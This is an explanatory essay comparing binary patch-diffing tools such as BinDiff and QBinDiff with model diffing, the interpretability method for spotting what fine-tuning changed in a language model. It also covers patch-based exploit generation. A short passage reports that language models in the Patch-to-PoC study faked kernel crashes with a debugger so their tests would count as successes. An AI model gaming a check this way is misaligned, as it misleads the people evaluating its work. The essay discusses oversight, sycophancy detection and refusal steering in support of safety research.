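# Binary patch diffing as a precedent for comparing base and fine-tuned models

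## Why compare two versions instead of reading one?

Patch diffing compares a program before and after an update to find what changed and which security flaw the update fixed. Security researchers have had dedicated tools for it since at least 2004, and they mostly use them on programs whose source code they cannot see. Model diffing is a newer practice in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It compares two models, usually a language model before and after further training, to find out what the training changed. Security researchers look for a flaw that the update removed, while interpretability researchers usually look for behaviour that the training added, especially unintended behaviour. Both compare versions because a whole program or model is too large to read, and they hope the difference will be small enough.

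### What a compiler leaves out

Programmers write source code as text in a language such as C. It includes names they choose, comments for their colleagues, and types that declare whether a value is a number, text or a record with several fields. A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. The resulting file is called a binary. A company that keeps its source code private ships only the binary.

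Compilation removes most of what makes source code readable. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists variable names, function names, comments and much of the type information among the losses. Loops and conditions become jumps between addresses, and a named field in a record becomes a distance in bytes from the start of the record. When optimising, compilers may also copy the body of a short function into a place that calls it, or reorder instructions so that the program runs faster. Many different source texts can produce the same binary, so no tool can work backwards with certainty to the one the programmer wrote. *SoK* (2026), a study of attempts to recover source code with language models, treats compilation as a one-way step for this reason. The same source text also produces different instructions on x86 and ARM, two common families of processor,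 according to *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known flaws in binaries.

Vendors also commonly strip the binary, which deletes the table of function names. An example in *SK2Decompile* (2025), probably from database code, has functions called deadlock_search and increment_cycle_stats. An analyst can guess from these names alone that the code looks for operations stuck waiting on each other. After stripping, the analyst sees labels like sub_FFB80, which record only a memory address.

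The analyst first uses a disassembler, which turns the bytes back into assembly language, a readable notation with one line for each machine instruction. It also identifies where functions begin and end, partly by rules of thumb, as *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) describes. *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects*, by the security researcher Halvar Flake (2004), gives a small example. A C function takes two numbers, a and b. It counts a down to zero, adding one to b at each step, then returns 1 if b exceeds 100 and 0 otherwise. These few lines of C become 21 instructions. The names a and b are gone, the limit of 100 appears in hexadecimal as 64, and the loop is a jump back to an earlier line.

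The shape of the function survives, though. A basic block is a sequence of instructions that always run together, from first to last. A control flow graph maps one function, with basic blocks as nodes and the possible jumps between them as edges. Flake's example has seven blocks and eight edges. The loop appears as a cycle, and the final test appears as a fork whose branches meet again at the exit. A call graph maps the whole program in the same way, with functions as nodes and calls as edges.

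Flake treats a binary as a graph of graphs, in which each node of the call graph contains a control flow graph. Flake's slides for the paper show why this helps in comparing versions. Adding one "if" changes a function's control flow graph, and replacing a risky text-copying routine with a safer one changes the call graph, whereas a compiler does not usually change a program's logic on its own.

### What training leaves behind

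A language model has no counterpart to a program's source code. Engineers write code for a neural network, but it specifies only the arithmetic and the training procedure. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A large model has billions of weights, and training finds their values through many small adjustments. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that people design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result.

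Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a much smaller and more selective set of material, such as sample conversations or human ratings of its answers. A fine-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, normally has the same layout of weights as its base model, but with different values.

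The network processes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Weights stay fixed after training while activations change with every input, so the weights are closer to a program's file on disk and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. As the AI company Anthropic points out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers can record every activation, and can also silence or stimulate any neuron and watch how the network responds.

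Reading them is harder. A neuron is one position in such a list, and interpreting the neurons one by one fails because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the model needs three concepts. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), web requests have (0, 1), and citations have (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to both Korean text and citations, and the second to both web requests and citations. Activations of (1.2, 1.6) are more simply explained by citations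 alone, since they are exactly twice the citation direction, but someone reading one neuron at a time would see some Korean text and some web requests.

A sparse autoencoder automates the search for the simpler account. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations, and it rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, ideally standing for one concept. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, training minimises the average of

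‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the list of activations, z holds the strength of every latent on that input, and D adds the latents' directions back together in those strengths. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the strengths and stretch the directions to match. In the toy case both accounts reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the citation latent alone has a total strength of 2 and the other two together have 2.8, so the citation latent wins. Researchers have extracted millions of latents from large models in this way, and many are far easier to interpret than neurons.

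Researchers typically label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The label is a guess about what the latent does, and they usually test it by steering. They add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes as the label predicts. Steering also works with directions from other sources, and Barez and colleagues give the example of one that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, depending on the sign. They caution that successful steering shows that a direction influences the behaviour, but not how the model normally produces it. They also treat superposition as a hypothesis and report concepts that do not lie along any single straight direction. A sparse autoencoder therefore gives a working approximation of what is in the network, whereas a disassembler that has found the right starting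 points gives the exact instructions that the processor will run.

### Cheap to change, costly to read again

In 2004 Flake started from the observation that changing source code and recompiling it takes relatively little work, while an analyst who has only the binaries must redo the whole analysis to find the change. Two groups tried to take advantage of this. The people who wrote SoBig, a family of computer worms, wanted to create as much work as possible for antivirus researchers, to gain more time to use the infected machines. Vendors of closed-source software hoped that attackers would need a long time to work out what a security update had fixed, and that customers would install it before then.

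Flake removed the imbalance with a tool that matches the functions of two builds by the shape of their graphs. It leaves substantially changed functions unmatched, so an analyst can go straight to them. It also carries function names and other findings from one build to the other. The analyst can therefore reuse work on the first build, which reduces the work on the second towards what the changes alone require.

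A similar imbalance exists for models. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computing than pretraining (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*), so a developer can produce several versions of one base model fairly easily. Looking inside a model takes more effort by comparison. Barez and colleagues note that it requires researchers' time, complicated experiments and slow iteration, as well as computing. They also warn that an explanation that held at one point in a model's training may not hold at another. A team that has studied one version is therefore in roughly the same position as Flake's analyst, not knowing how much of its work still applies when the next version arrives.

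### From code review to model diffing

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a large body of earlier work that measured how similar two neural networks' internal representations were as a whole, often with a single score. Such a score shows how much the representations differ, but not what the differences are.

Lindsey and colleagues trace the more ambitious idea to the Clarity team at OpenAI, which to their knowledge was the first to set out the problem, in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team and is a co-author of the crosscoder note, presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), published an early public description in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which set out Olah's position as Hubinger understood it. Olah replied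 that the account was pretty accurate. In the post, model diffing means systematically comparing models at the level of concepts, and Hubinger suggested that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training. LessWrong credits the phrase to this post.

The term spread after October 2024, when Lindsey and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, published their note introducing the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once, so that each latent has a direction in each model. The case for using it came from software practice, where programmers review a program through its successive changes. Similarly, one might hope to review a model's safety by looking at how the model has changed since a version already in use.

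Later work also draws the analogy with software. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) start from version control, which programmers use to track changes, and add another reason to want something similar for models. Ordinary safety tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for, and a comparison might reveal the others. As a hypothetical example, they suggest that it might have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the same idea to general readers, using the example of a programmer who reviews the 50 lines that changed and not the other million.

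Binary diffing is a closer precedent than code review for comparing model weights, because in both cases the analyst has no readable source for either version. A code reviewer reads the change in the language a colleague wrote it in, with names and comments intact, and can find it with a plain line-by-line comparison. An analyst comparing binaries or models must first recover units to compare, which are functions in binaries and latents in models. The analyst must then match units in the old version to units in the new, and work out what a changed unit does without help from its maker.

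A raw comparison is also misleading in both cases. Flake's slides explain why an ordinary text comparison works badly on binaries. Adding a field to a record shifts the offset of every field after it, a few new lines can lead the compiler to use different registers (the processor's small storage slots), and changing the size of one function can alter code in unrelated ones, so most differences between two builds are irrelevant. Fine-tuning can likewise slightly change weights all over a network, and a reader would learn very little about behaviour from a list of those changes.

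Olah saw interpretability as closer to analyzing binaries than to reviewing code. According to evhub, he likened fully understanding a network to reverse compilation, which would turn the network into code that people could follow, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, doubted that such code could be faithful, because networks compute with continuous quantities and code is discrete. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team replied with a working standard, that an interpretable network should be able to replace the original without changing its accuracy. That standard is hard to meet for a whole network. Model diffing is appealing because it only has to explain one change, but this is less work only if two premises hold.

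### A small change and a safe remainder

One premise is that fine-tuning changes the model only a little. Dumas and colleagues argue that fine-tuning uses less compute and makes more targeted changes than pretraining, so its effects should be easier to understand than the full model. They borrow the popular image of the base model as a monster and chat training as a mask put on it, and propose to study the mask by itself. A small change here has to mean that few concepts or mechanisms change, since fine-tuning may move very many weights slightly. Lindsey and colleagues drew hope from several results that suggest this, including a finding that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely keep working on its fine-tuned versions. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because an autoencoder trained on the base model can describe most of the fine-tuned model's activations well and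 still miss the few that matter for safety.

Comparing two versions also assumes that an analyst can ignore whatever did not change. Anthropic illustrates this with an encyclopedia editor who checks only the new entries in a new edition, because new errors can only be there. The editor has good reason to trust the previous edition, but it is less obvious that an analyst can trust a base model. Dumas and colleagues themselves think that base models can probably show some worrying behaviours, including flattery, with fine-tuning changing how often they appear and what triggers them.

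Unlike encyclopedia entries, the parts of a program also affect one another. An unchanged function can behave differently if a changed one passes it different data. The parts of a language model are even more interdependent. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer works on the running sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, so a small change in an early layer can affect every later one.

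## How does BinDiff match two builds of a program?

BinDiff, a widely used tool for patch diffing, grew out of the graph comparison method that Flake published in 2004. It takes the disassembly of two builds and tries to pair every function in the old build with its counterpart in the new one. A wrong pair can hide a real change or make an unchanged function look changed.

### Why comparing bytes fails

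Editing one function can change the bytes of unrelated functions, largely because of calls. On x86, an ordinary call instruction stores the distance in bytes to the function it calls. If a new check adds 16 bytes to one function, the stored distance changes in every call that crosses those bytes, even in functions nobody edited.

Recompiling can also change the instructions themselves. In *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects* (2005), Dullien and Rolles list branch inversion alongside the changes of register and instruction order described earlier. In branch inversion, the compiler turns "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal" and swaps the two blocks that follow, so the function still does the same thing.

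Comparing instructions instead of bytes also leaves a lot of noise. Flake cites a method by Todd Sabin that matched basic blocks by their instructions. With this method, 3–5% of all instructions showed up as changed between two versions of a program. In a program of a million instructions, an analyst would have at least 30,000 to check.

Recent firmware (the software built into a device) has the same problem. *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (Gardiner, 2026) compares the firmware of truck brake controllers before and after a safety recall. The bytes differed across both memory regions that the update rewrote, but the update had mostly just deleted functions, and the remaining ones had moved to lower addresses.

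### Three numbers for each function

Flake's method ignores the instructions and gives each function a signature of three counts: basic blocks, edges between them, and calls to other functions. The small C function in the previous section has the signature (7, 8, 0). Before counting, the tool merges blocks that the compiler or linker split without changing the logic, as Microsoft's linker often did.

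BinDiff first compares functions across the whole program. It pairs an old function with a new one if they have the same signature and no other function in either build has it. Small functions often fail this test because a handful of blocks can be arranged in only a few ways, and many small functions share the same arrangement.

BinDiff then uses the call graph to find more matches. For each pair of functions it has matched, it collects the functions that the old version calls and those that the new version calls, and applies the same rule within these two much smaller sets. A signature that dozens of functions share across a program may occur only once among the functions that a single function calls. BinDiff repeats this step for each new pair and stops when it finds no more.

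A program with four functions is enough to show this. Only the last one differs between the builds.

| Old function | Signature | Calls | New function | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | (12, 18, 4) | f2 twice, f4 twice | g1 | (12, 18, 4) |
| f2 | (5, 6, 1) | f3 | g2 | (5, 6, 1) |
| f3 | (5, 6, 1) | f4 | g3 | (5, 6, 1) |
| f4 | (8, 11, 2) | two library functions | g4 | (9, 13, 2) |

The new functions make the same calls as the old ones. The tool pairs f1 with g1 first, because they are the only functions with the signature (12, 18, 4). It cannot yet pair f2 or f3, because f2, f3, g2 and g3 all have the same signature. It cannot yet pair f4 either, because no function in the new build has the signature (8, 11, 2).

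BinDiff next compares the functions called by f1 (f2 and f4) with those called by g1 (g2 and g4). The signature (5, 6, 1) appears only once in each set, so BinDiff matches f2 with g2. f2 calls only f3, and g2 calls only g3, so these match as well. f3 calls f4 and g3 calls g4, but the signatures of f4 and g4 differ, so the search ends there. An analyst who opens f4 and g4 finds one more block and two more edges, which is what a new check adds if it jumps straight to the function's exit on failure.

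Flake tried the method on two versions of wininet.dll, a Windows library, from successive service packs of Windows XP. The versions had 2,310 and 2,321 functions, and the tool matched 1,522 of them in 183 seconds. In the much smaller msgsvc.dll, it matched 100 of the old version's 134 functions in under five seconds. About a third of the functions in wininet.dll had no match. An unmatched function may still be unchanged, because the rule leaves out functions whose signatures never become unique.

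### Pairing the functions that changed

f4 clearly became g4, since they are the only functions left unmatched. Matching is harder in real updates. When Flake compared two builds of a Microsoft library for H.323, a protocol for video calls, 11 functions in the old build and 8 in the new one were left unmatched. Only manual inspection showed that three on each side were the same functions with a small change.

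Dullien and Rolles automated this step by looking for the nearest signature instead of an identical one. (Halvar Flake is Thomas Dullien's pseudonym.) They treat each signature as a point in space and measure the straight-line distance between points. For f4 and g4 it is

√((9 − 8)² + (13 − 11)² + (2 − 2)²) = √5 ≈ 2.2

while g2 and g3 are both about 5.9 away from f4, and g1 is about 8.3 away. The tool pairs f4 with g4 and presents them as one changed function. If two candidates are equally near, it picks neither. The looser rule has a cost, since a function that the update deleted will usually have a nearest neighbour too, and may end up paired with something unrelated.

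Dullien and Rolles spread matches to a matched function's callers as well as its callees. They then repeated the procedure inside each pair of matched functions, matching blocks and finally single instructions. A block's signature consists of its distance from the function's entry, its distance to the exit and the number of calls it makes. An edit often changes only one region of a function, so blocks before that region keep their distance from the entry and blocks after it keep their distance to the exit.

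BinDiff uses a small primes product to recognise code that the compiler has reordered. It assigns a different prime number to each kind of instruction, then multiplies the primes of all the instructions in a block or function. If mov is 3, add is 5 and cmp is 7, a sequence containing one of each gives 105 in any order. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so two pieces of code with the same product contain the same kinds of instruction in the same quantities. In practice, BinDiff keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴, which is faster but means that long sequences with different instructions could occasionally share a value.

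The two researchers tested the tool on Bagle, a family of malicious programs. They had already analysed and annotated one variant, Bagle.W, and compared it with an untouched disassembly of Bagle.X. The tool matched all but six functions in the new variant, and only three of the matched functions had changed significantly. It carried over 1,514 of the 1,524 comments in the matched functions. The comparison took less than 30 seconds and left nine functions to read. On the H.323 library, the improved tool reported 8 changed functions out of 1,655.

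### What BinDiff compares today

Version 8 of BinDiff still relies on the structure of the program, but it has many more ways to recognise a function. zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* lists them roughly in order of how reliable their matches are. These are some of the main ones:

| Attribute | What has to agree | Rated match quality |
|---|---|---|
| Byte hash | The function's raw bytes | Very good |
| Name hash | The function's real name, where the binary has kept it | Very good |
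| MD index of the control flow graph | The function's shape | Good |
| Prime product | The kinds of instruction, in any order | Good |
| MD index of the call graph | The function's position in the program | Good |
| String references | The text the function refers to, such as error messages | Medium |
| Loop count | The number of loops | Poor |
| Call sequence | The place where an already matched caller calls it | Very poor |

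A hash is a short value computed from data, and equal data always give equal hashes. The MD index is a number that summarises the shape of a graph. It uses the edges into and out of each node and, in its stricter form, the node's level between entry and exit. It can therefore distinguish many functions that have the same number of blocks and edges but arrange them differently.

BinDiff computes one attribute at a time for every unmatched function. If a value occurs exactly once in each build, BinDiff matches the two functions that have it. If several functions share the value, BinDiff drills down by trying the next attribute on only those functions. If f2 and f3 in the example had shared an MD index but not a prime product, drilling down would have told them apart without using the call graph. A function whose value does not occur in the other build stays unmatched for now.

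After each new match, BinDiff examines the callers and callees of the pair in the same way. It also matches the blocks inside the two functions and uses the matched blocks to pair up the functions they call. It then repeats this on the remaining functions with the next attribute. BinDiff therefore matches the easy cases first with strong attributes, and uses weak ones only to distinguish among the functions that are left. String references are useful for error-handling code, which often has little structure but prints distinctive messages.

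Every match comes with two scores between 0 and 1. Confidence reflects the quality of the attributes that produced the match. It is a weighted average, designed so that a few weak block matches do not spoil an otherwise strong result. Similarity measures how much of the two functions agrees:

similarity ≈ confidence × (0.25 E + 0.15 B + 0.10 I + 0.50 M)

E, B and I are the shares of matched edges, blocks and instructions, and M measures how close the two MD indices are. To find what an update changed, an analyst sorts the matched functions by similarity and starts with those below 1. BinDiff also marks the type of change, such as a different graph, a different instruction or an inverted branch. It calculates a similar score for the whole program, leaving out library functions so that two unrelated programs do not look alike merely because they use the same library.

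### From SABRE to open source

Koret's *Past and Present of Program Diffing* traces the idea to a talk Flake gave at a Black Hat security conference in 2003. Flake's company SABRE, later renamed zynamics, began selling BinDiff in 2004. Rolf Rolles rewrote it to match individual blocks, and Flake and Sören Meyer-Eppler rewrote the core again in about 2007. Google acquired zynamics in 2011 and made BinDiff free in March 2016. *BinDiff now available for free* (Blichmann, 2016) reports that Google had already used the engine for billions of comparisons to sort malware into families. Google released the source code in 2023.

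Joxean Koret wrote Diaphora, the best-known alternative to BinDiff, in 2015 because he was frustrated with BinDiff, which had seen few updates under Google. He was studying antivirus products whose core files changed as often as daily, and had written about ten scripts to carry notes from one version to the next. Like BinDiff, Diaphora applies its rules from most to least reliable, but it can use a decompiler, which turns machine code into text resembling C. Analysts can then compare two versions of a function in this text instead of in assembly language. Ghidriff is a newer tool for Ghidra, the free disassembler from the US National Security Agency.

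*QBinDiff* (Cohen, David and colleagues, 2024) compares these tools and describes BinDiff as fast and compatible with several disassemblers. It rates Diaphora's matches as precise but says that Diaphora misses more matches.

### Matching as graph alignment

BinDiff builds its mapping pair by pair, and each pair influences where it looks next. Mengin and Rossi (2021), in *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation*, object that spreading from neighbour to neighbour can produce a mapping that is consistent locally and still miss a better one for the program as a whole. Their tool, QBinDiff, scores complete mappings. It tries to maximise

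α × S + (1 − α) × C

where S is the total similarity of all paired functions, each scored from 0 to 1, and C is the number of calls that the mapping preserves. A call counts as preserved if one function calls another in the old build and their partners do the same in the new build. No function can belong to more than one pair. The setting α decides how much the contents of functions count relative to the call graph, and its default value is 0.75.

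In the four-function example, suppose that identical functions score 1 and that f4 and g4 score 0.9. We count each link between two functions once and leave out the library functions. The correct mapping, which pairs f4 with g4 despite the change, has a total similarity of 3.9 and preserves all four links, so it scores 0.75 × 3.9 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.925. If f2 and f3 look alike, swapping their partners leaves the total similarity unchanged but preserves only the link from f1 to f4, so the score drops to 3.175.

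Two builds with four functions each have only 24 complete mappings between them, but with thousands of functions there are too many for any computer to try. QBinDiff uses belief propagation to approximate the best mapping. It scores every candidate pair of functions and updates all the scores in rounds. A pair's score rises when the functions around it also seem to match, and falls when one of its two functions has a stronger candidate match elsewhere.

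Mengin and Rossi tested QBinDiff on every pair of versions of three open-source programs. They worked out the correct matches between successive versions by hand, using source code, change logs and function names, and chained these matches together for versions further apart. They then stripped the names from the binaries and ran the tools. Recall is the share of correct matches that a tool found.

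| Program | Versions | Comparisons | QBinDiff recall | BinDiff recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 18 | 153 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Libsodium | 33 | 528 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| OpenSSL | 17 | 136 | 0.783 | 0.681 |

QBinDiff does substantially better on OpenSSL, but it took about five minutes per comparison, while BinDiff took about four seconds. BinDiff was also more precise on Libsodium, where 75.2% of the pairs it reported were correct, compared with 72.2% for QBinDiff, whose settings forced it to pair as many functions as possible. The averages include versions that are far apart, but all the methods were nearly perfect on closely related ones, so the choice of tool probably matters less for an ordinary security update than the table suggests.

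The test also included neural networks that other researchers had designed to recognise similar functions. These networks did no better than Mengin and Rossi's simple weighted counts of instructions, blocks and calls, even after training on functions from the same three programs. In almost all cases, the method of choosing pairs mattered more than the measure of similarity.

Gardiner's brake controllers were a harder case for BinDiff. It wrongly paired the interrupt handler for one serial port, the code that the processor runs when the port signals for attention, with the handler for another. QBinDiff gave useful results once Gardiner had specified the correct pairs of interrupt handlers as anchors for matching the rest. Across three versions of the controller, it found 104 to 127 deleted functions, 11 to 13 modified ones and no new ones. Between 87% and 90% of the old functions were unchanged.

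Getting that far took considerable preparation, because the disassembler could not follow many of the jumps and calls in the firmware. Even after Gardiner wrote scripts to help it, the functions it found covered only 60–80% of the changed bytes in the main part of the program, and no matching method can compare functions that the disassembler missed.

### Missed changes and false ones

Flake acknowledged in 2004 that comparing structure misses any edit that doesn't change the graph. If a programmer changes the limit in the small C function from 100 to 50, one number in one instruction changes and the signature is still (7, 8, 0). A vendor makes the same kind of edit when it fixes a flaw by enlarging a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data). Flake considered such security fixes very rare but gave no figures.

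BinDiff's later attributes reduce this error without removing it. Almost any edit alters the byte hash, so a function with a new constant fails the strictest test, and BinDiff has to match it by another attribute, which it names next to the match. Many unchanged functions also fail this test because addresses have moved. Prime products help when the kind of instruction changes. For instance, if a programmer makes a signed number unsigned, the compiler may replace one conditional jump with another without changing the graph. Prime products do not help with the limit of 50, since both builds use the same compare instruction.

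BinDiff's similarity score is calculated without the values and addresses that instructions work on, so two matched functions with a perfect score of 1 can still contain the fix that the analyst is looking for. zynamics lists a marker for such changes as not yet implemented. The analyst is more likely to spot the fix in decompiled text, where constants normally appear.

Most false changes come from the compiler. Flake tried the 2004 method on many programs and found that it never marked an unchanged pair as changed, but made an exception for heavy optimisation such as inlining, where the compiler copies one function into another. If the compiler inlines f3 into f2 in the new build only, g2 has more blocks and calls g4 directly, and g3 may disappear. A comparison would then show one changed function and one deleted function, although nobody had touched the source code. Quarkslab's *QBinDiff*,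 the 2023 announcement of the tool's public release, points out that a one-to-one mapping cannot represent inlining.

Different compiler settings can cause such changes throughout a program. *ReGraph* (2025) notes that they significantly alter control flow graphs, which limits comparisons between optimisation levels or types of processor. Mengin and Rossi used one compiler and one setting, so their benchmark does not test this problem. Cohen and colleagues mixed compilers and settings, and QBinDiff outperformed the other tools, although they think the standard ones do a great job in common cases. A vendor's successive builds are usually a common case, provided the vendor has not switched compilers between them.

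Developers can also cause false changes on purpose by obfuscating their code to make it hard to analyse. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *KHAOS*, sharply reduced the accuracy of several matching tools by splitting functions and merging the pieces with other functions.

According to Ye, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Semantic-Aware Binary Diffing with High-Confidence Dynamic Instruction Alignment*, current tools still start from a few confident matches and work outwards, but aggressive optimisation can disrupt matches based on the form of the code. Their system, Barracuda, matches code by what it computes. It runs selected paths through each function with fixed inputs and looks for instructions in the two builds that produce the same values. It found 24% more matching instructions to use as anchors, with a precision of 92.1%. Adding these anchors to two existing tools raised their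 F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by 12.3 to 42.7 percentage points for DeepBinDiff and 2.2 to 4.1 points for SigmaDiff.

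## How much does a patch reveal about the flaw it fixes?

Function matching shows an analyst what an update changed, but the analyst still has to work out which change fixes a security flaw, what the flaw was and which inputs trigger it. Attackers and defenders want to do this quickly, because many machines keep running the old build for days or months after the fix becomes public. Security researchers call this period the patch gap, and they call a flaw an n-day if it has a public fix that some machines still lack.

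### Two Microsoft updates from 2004

Flake's 2004 paper includes two analyses of real updates. One began with a warning from NISCC, a British government body, about flaws in many programs that handle H.323 video calls. Microsoft's ISA Server was affected, but Microsoft refused to publish details. The only clue was NISCC's statement that the problem was in how the software decoded ASN.1, a standard format for structured data.

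The comparison left 11 functions in the old version of Microsoft's H.323 library unmatched, or 10 according to the paper's table. Flake then paired three of them by hand with functions in the new version, and each had gained a single check. The largest grew from 22 blocks and 40 edges to 26 blocks and 46 edges, while its number of calls stayed at 21.

All three functions read a 32-bit number from incoming data and passed it to a helper function in another library. The new build first checks that the number is below 129. To find out why a large number was dangerous, Flake read the helper function, which used the number to calculate how much memory to reserve. A large enough number made the result overflow 32 bits and wrap round to a very small value. The program then copied data into a block of memory that was too small and overwrote whatever came next, which could give an attacker control.

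Microsoft had added the check to the H.323 library and left the helper function unchanged, so any other program that called the helper needed its own check. Flake searched the rest of the system and found two programs without one: a Windows component that handles H.323 for other applications, and the conferencing program NetMeeting. Attackers could exploit both remotely, and Microsoft did not fix them until a few months later. The analysis took less than three hours and exposed two unfixed flaws as well as the fixed one.

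The other update changed the Windows library for SSL, the protocol that then secured most web connections. Microsoft said in its bulletin that an attacker could take full control of a server, and that the flaw was in the code for PCT, an obsolete protocol that the library still supported. More than 20 functions had changed, but only one had a name that suggested PCT. Its old version took a string, inverted every character and appended the result to the original. The new version ensured that the combined string did not exceed 32 characters.

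Flake found and understood this flaw in less than 30 minutes and had a reliable exploit within 10 hours of starting. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the attacker wants. Administrators at the time commonly waited a week or two before installing an update, which Flake called highly dangerous.

### From a new check to a dangerous input

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues partly automated the step from patch to exploit in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. They relied on the fact that programmers often fix a flaw by adding a missing input check, as Microsoft did in both of the 2004 cases. An input that fails the new check will probably trigger the flaw in the old build.

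A smaller version of their own example shows the idea. Suppose a program reads a number from 0 to 255 and reserves s = input + 2 bytes of memory, but stores s in a single byte, so that 256 wraps round to 0. The patch makes the program stop unless s is greater than the input. The dangerous inputs are then the solutions of

(input + 2) mod 256 ≤ input

which are 254 and 255. Anyone who can read the new check can find them without having known about the flaw.

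In a real program, the input passes through many calculations and branches before it reaches the check. Their system collects the conditions an input must meet to reach the check and fail it, combines them into one formula, and passes the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy it. The formula may have no solution if it covers only one recorded run of the program, and it may be too large to solve if it covers every possible run. For two of the five programs they tried, the method worked only when they followed a recorded run part of the way and considered all the possible paths from there.

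| Vulnerable Microsoft code | What the comparison found | Time to an exploit, including the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Interface library, reachable from a web page | 21 changed functions, 5 new ones | 6 min 18 s |
| Filter for web requests | 4 changed functions, 1 new one | 28 s |
| Network driver | 1 changed function | 3 min 6 s |
| Graphics library | 5 new checks | 1 min 59 s |
| Reader for PNG images | Changes in 1 function | 2 min 11 s |

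These times cover only the check that led to the flaw. If the system had started with the functions that changed least, it would have reached that check first in four programs and third in the interface library. As far as Brumley and colleagues knew, nobody had published an exploit for three of the five flaws.

Errata Security, a security firm that analysed patches a couple of times a month, objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that these outputs were not working exploits. An analyst also has to get the input to the vulnerable function from outside the program, turn a crash into control of the machine, and adapt the result to different systems. In the firm's experience, the automated step usually took a couple of minutes by hand, and reaching the function was the hardest part.

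The objection is partly right. Brumley and colleagues count any input that breaks a chosen safety rule as an exploit, and several of their first outputs only crashed the program. They also supplied part of the route to the flaw. For the interface library, they recorded Internet Explorer loading an ordinary web page that already used the vulnerable function. But they report taking control of three of the programs through repeated attempts, and their exploit for the web filter could read files in protected folders, which was all that flaw allowed.

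### Testing an input on both builds

Brumley and colleagues also gave a precise definition of success. Let P be the old build, P′ the patched build, and φ a rule that classifies a run of a program as safe or unsafe. The goal is an input x for which

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

The first condition rules out changes that don't affect behaviour. If a compiler turns the check i > 10 into i − 1 > 9, a comparison tool may report a new check, but every ordinary value of i gives the same result in both. The second condition rules out unrelated flaws. An input that breaks both builds reveals a different flaw or an incomplete fix, which may be useful but doesn't explain the patch. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes a system that found 32 flaws that could still be triggered after the patch.

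A crash on the old build alone is weaker evidence. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the source code patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and had them try to crash the unpatched version. Their script counted any kernel crash as a success, so they inspected the stronger model's successes by hand to check that each had triggered the right flaw. In four cases, a model had faked a crash by using a debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. Rerunning the input on a clean machine without the debugger would expose these fake crashes.

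A diagnosis can still be right when no such input is found. *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested a language model on 20 security updates for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. In the update to Expat, a library that reads XML files, the model named the right function and the right type of flaw, but the old and new builds behaved the same on all 41 test inputs. The patch guarded against sizes too large for small test files to reach. Only two of the 20 updates yielded an input on which the builds behaved differently, and neither input caused a crash.

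### Language models as patch readers

Language models have made the diagnosis much easier. In *Patch Wednesday*, Dahan (2025) of the internet company Akamai describes PatchDiff-AI, a system that explains Microsoft's monthly security fixes. It uses the public advisory for a flaw to choose the Windows file that probably contains the flaw. It then disassembles the builds of that file from before and after the patch and compares them with BinDiff. A language model reads the changes most likely to be relevant and writes a report on the flaw's cause.

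Dahan ran it on Windows 11 updates from March to May 2025 and checked a selection of the reports by hand. The system identified the right file in 88.6% of cases, the right function in 83.9% and the right cause in 71.4%. The average report cost about 14 cents.

Dahan also estimates that the model succeeds about 96% of the time when it has the correct code, excluding reports that failed for lack of context, for example because an analysis tool crashed. The system found the correct function in 83.9% of all cases and explained the flaw correctly in 71.4%, which implies a success rate nearer 85%. On either figure, a large share of the failures happened before the model had the right code to read.

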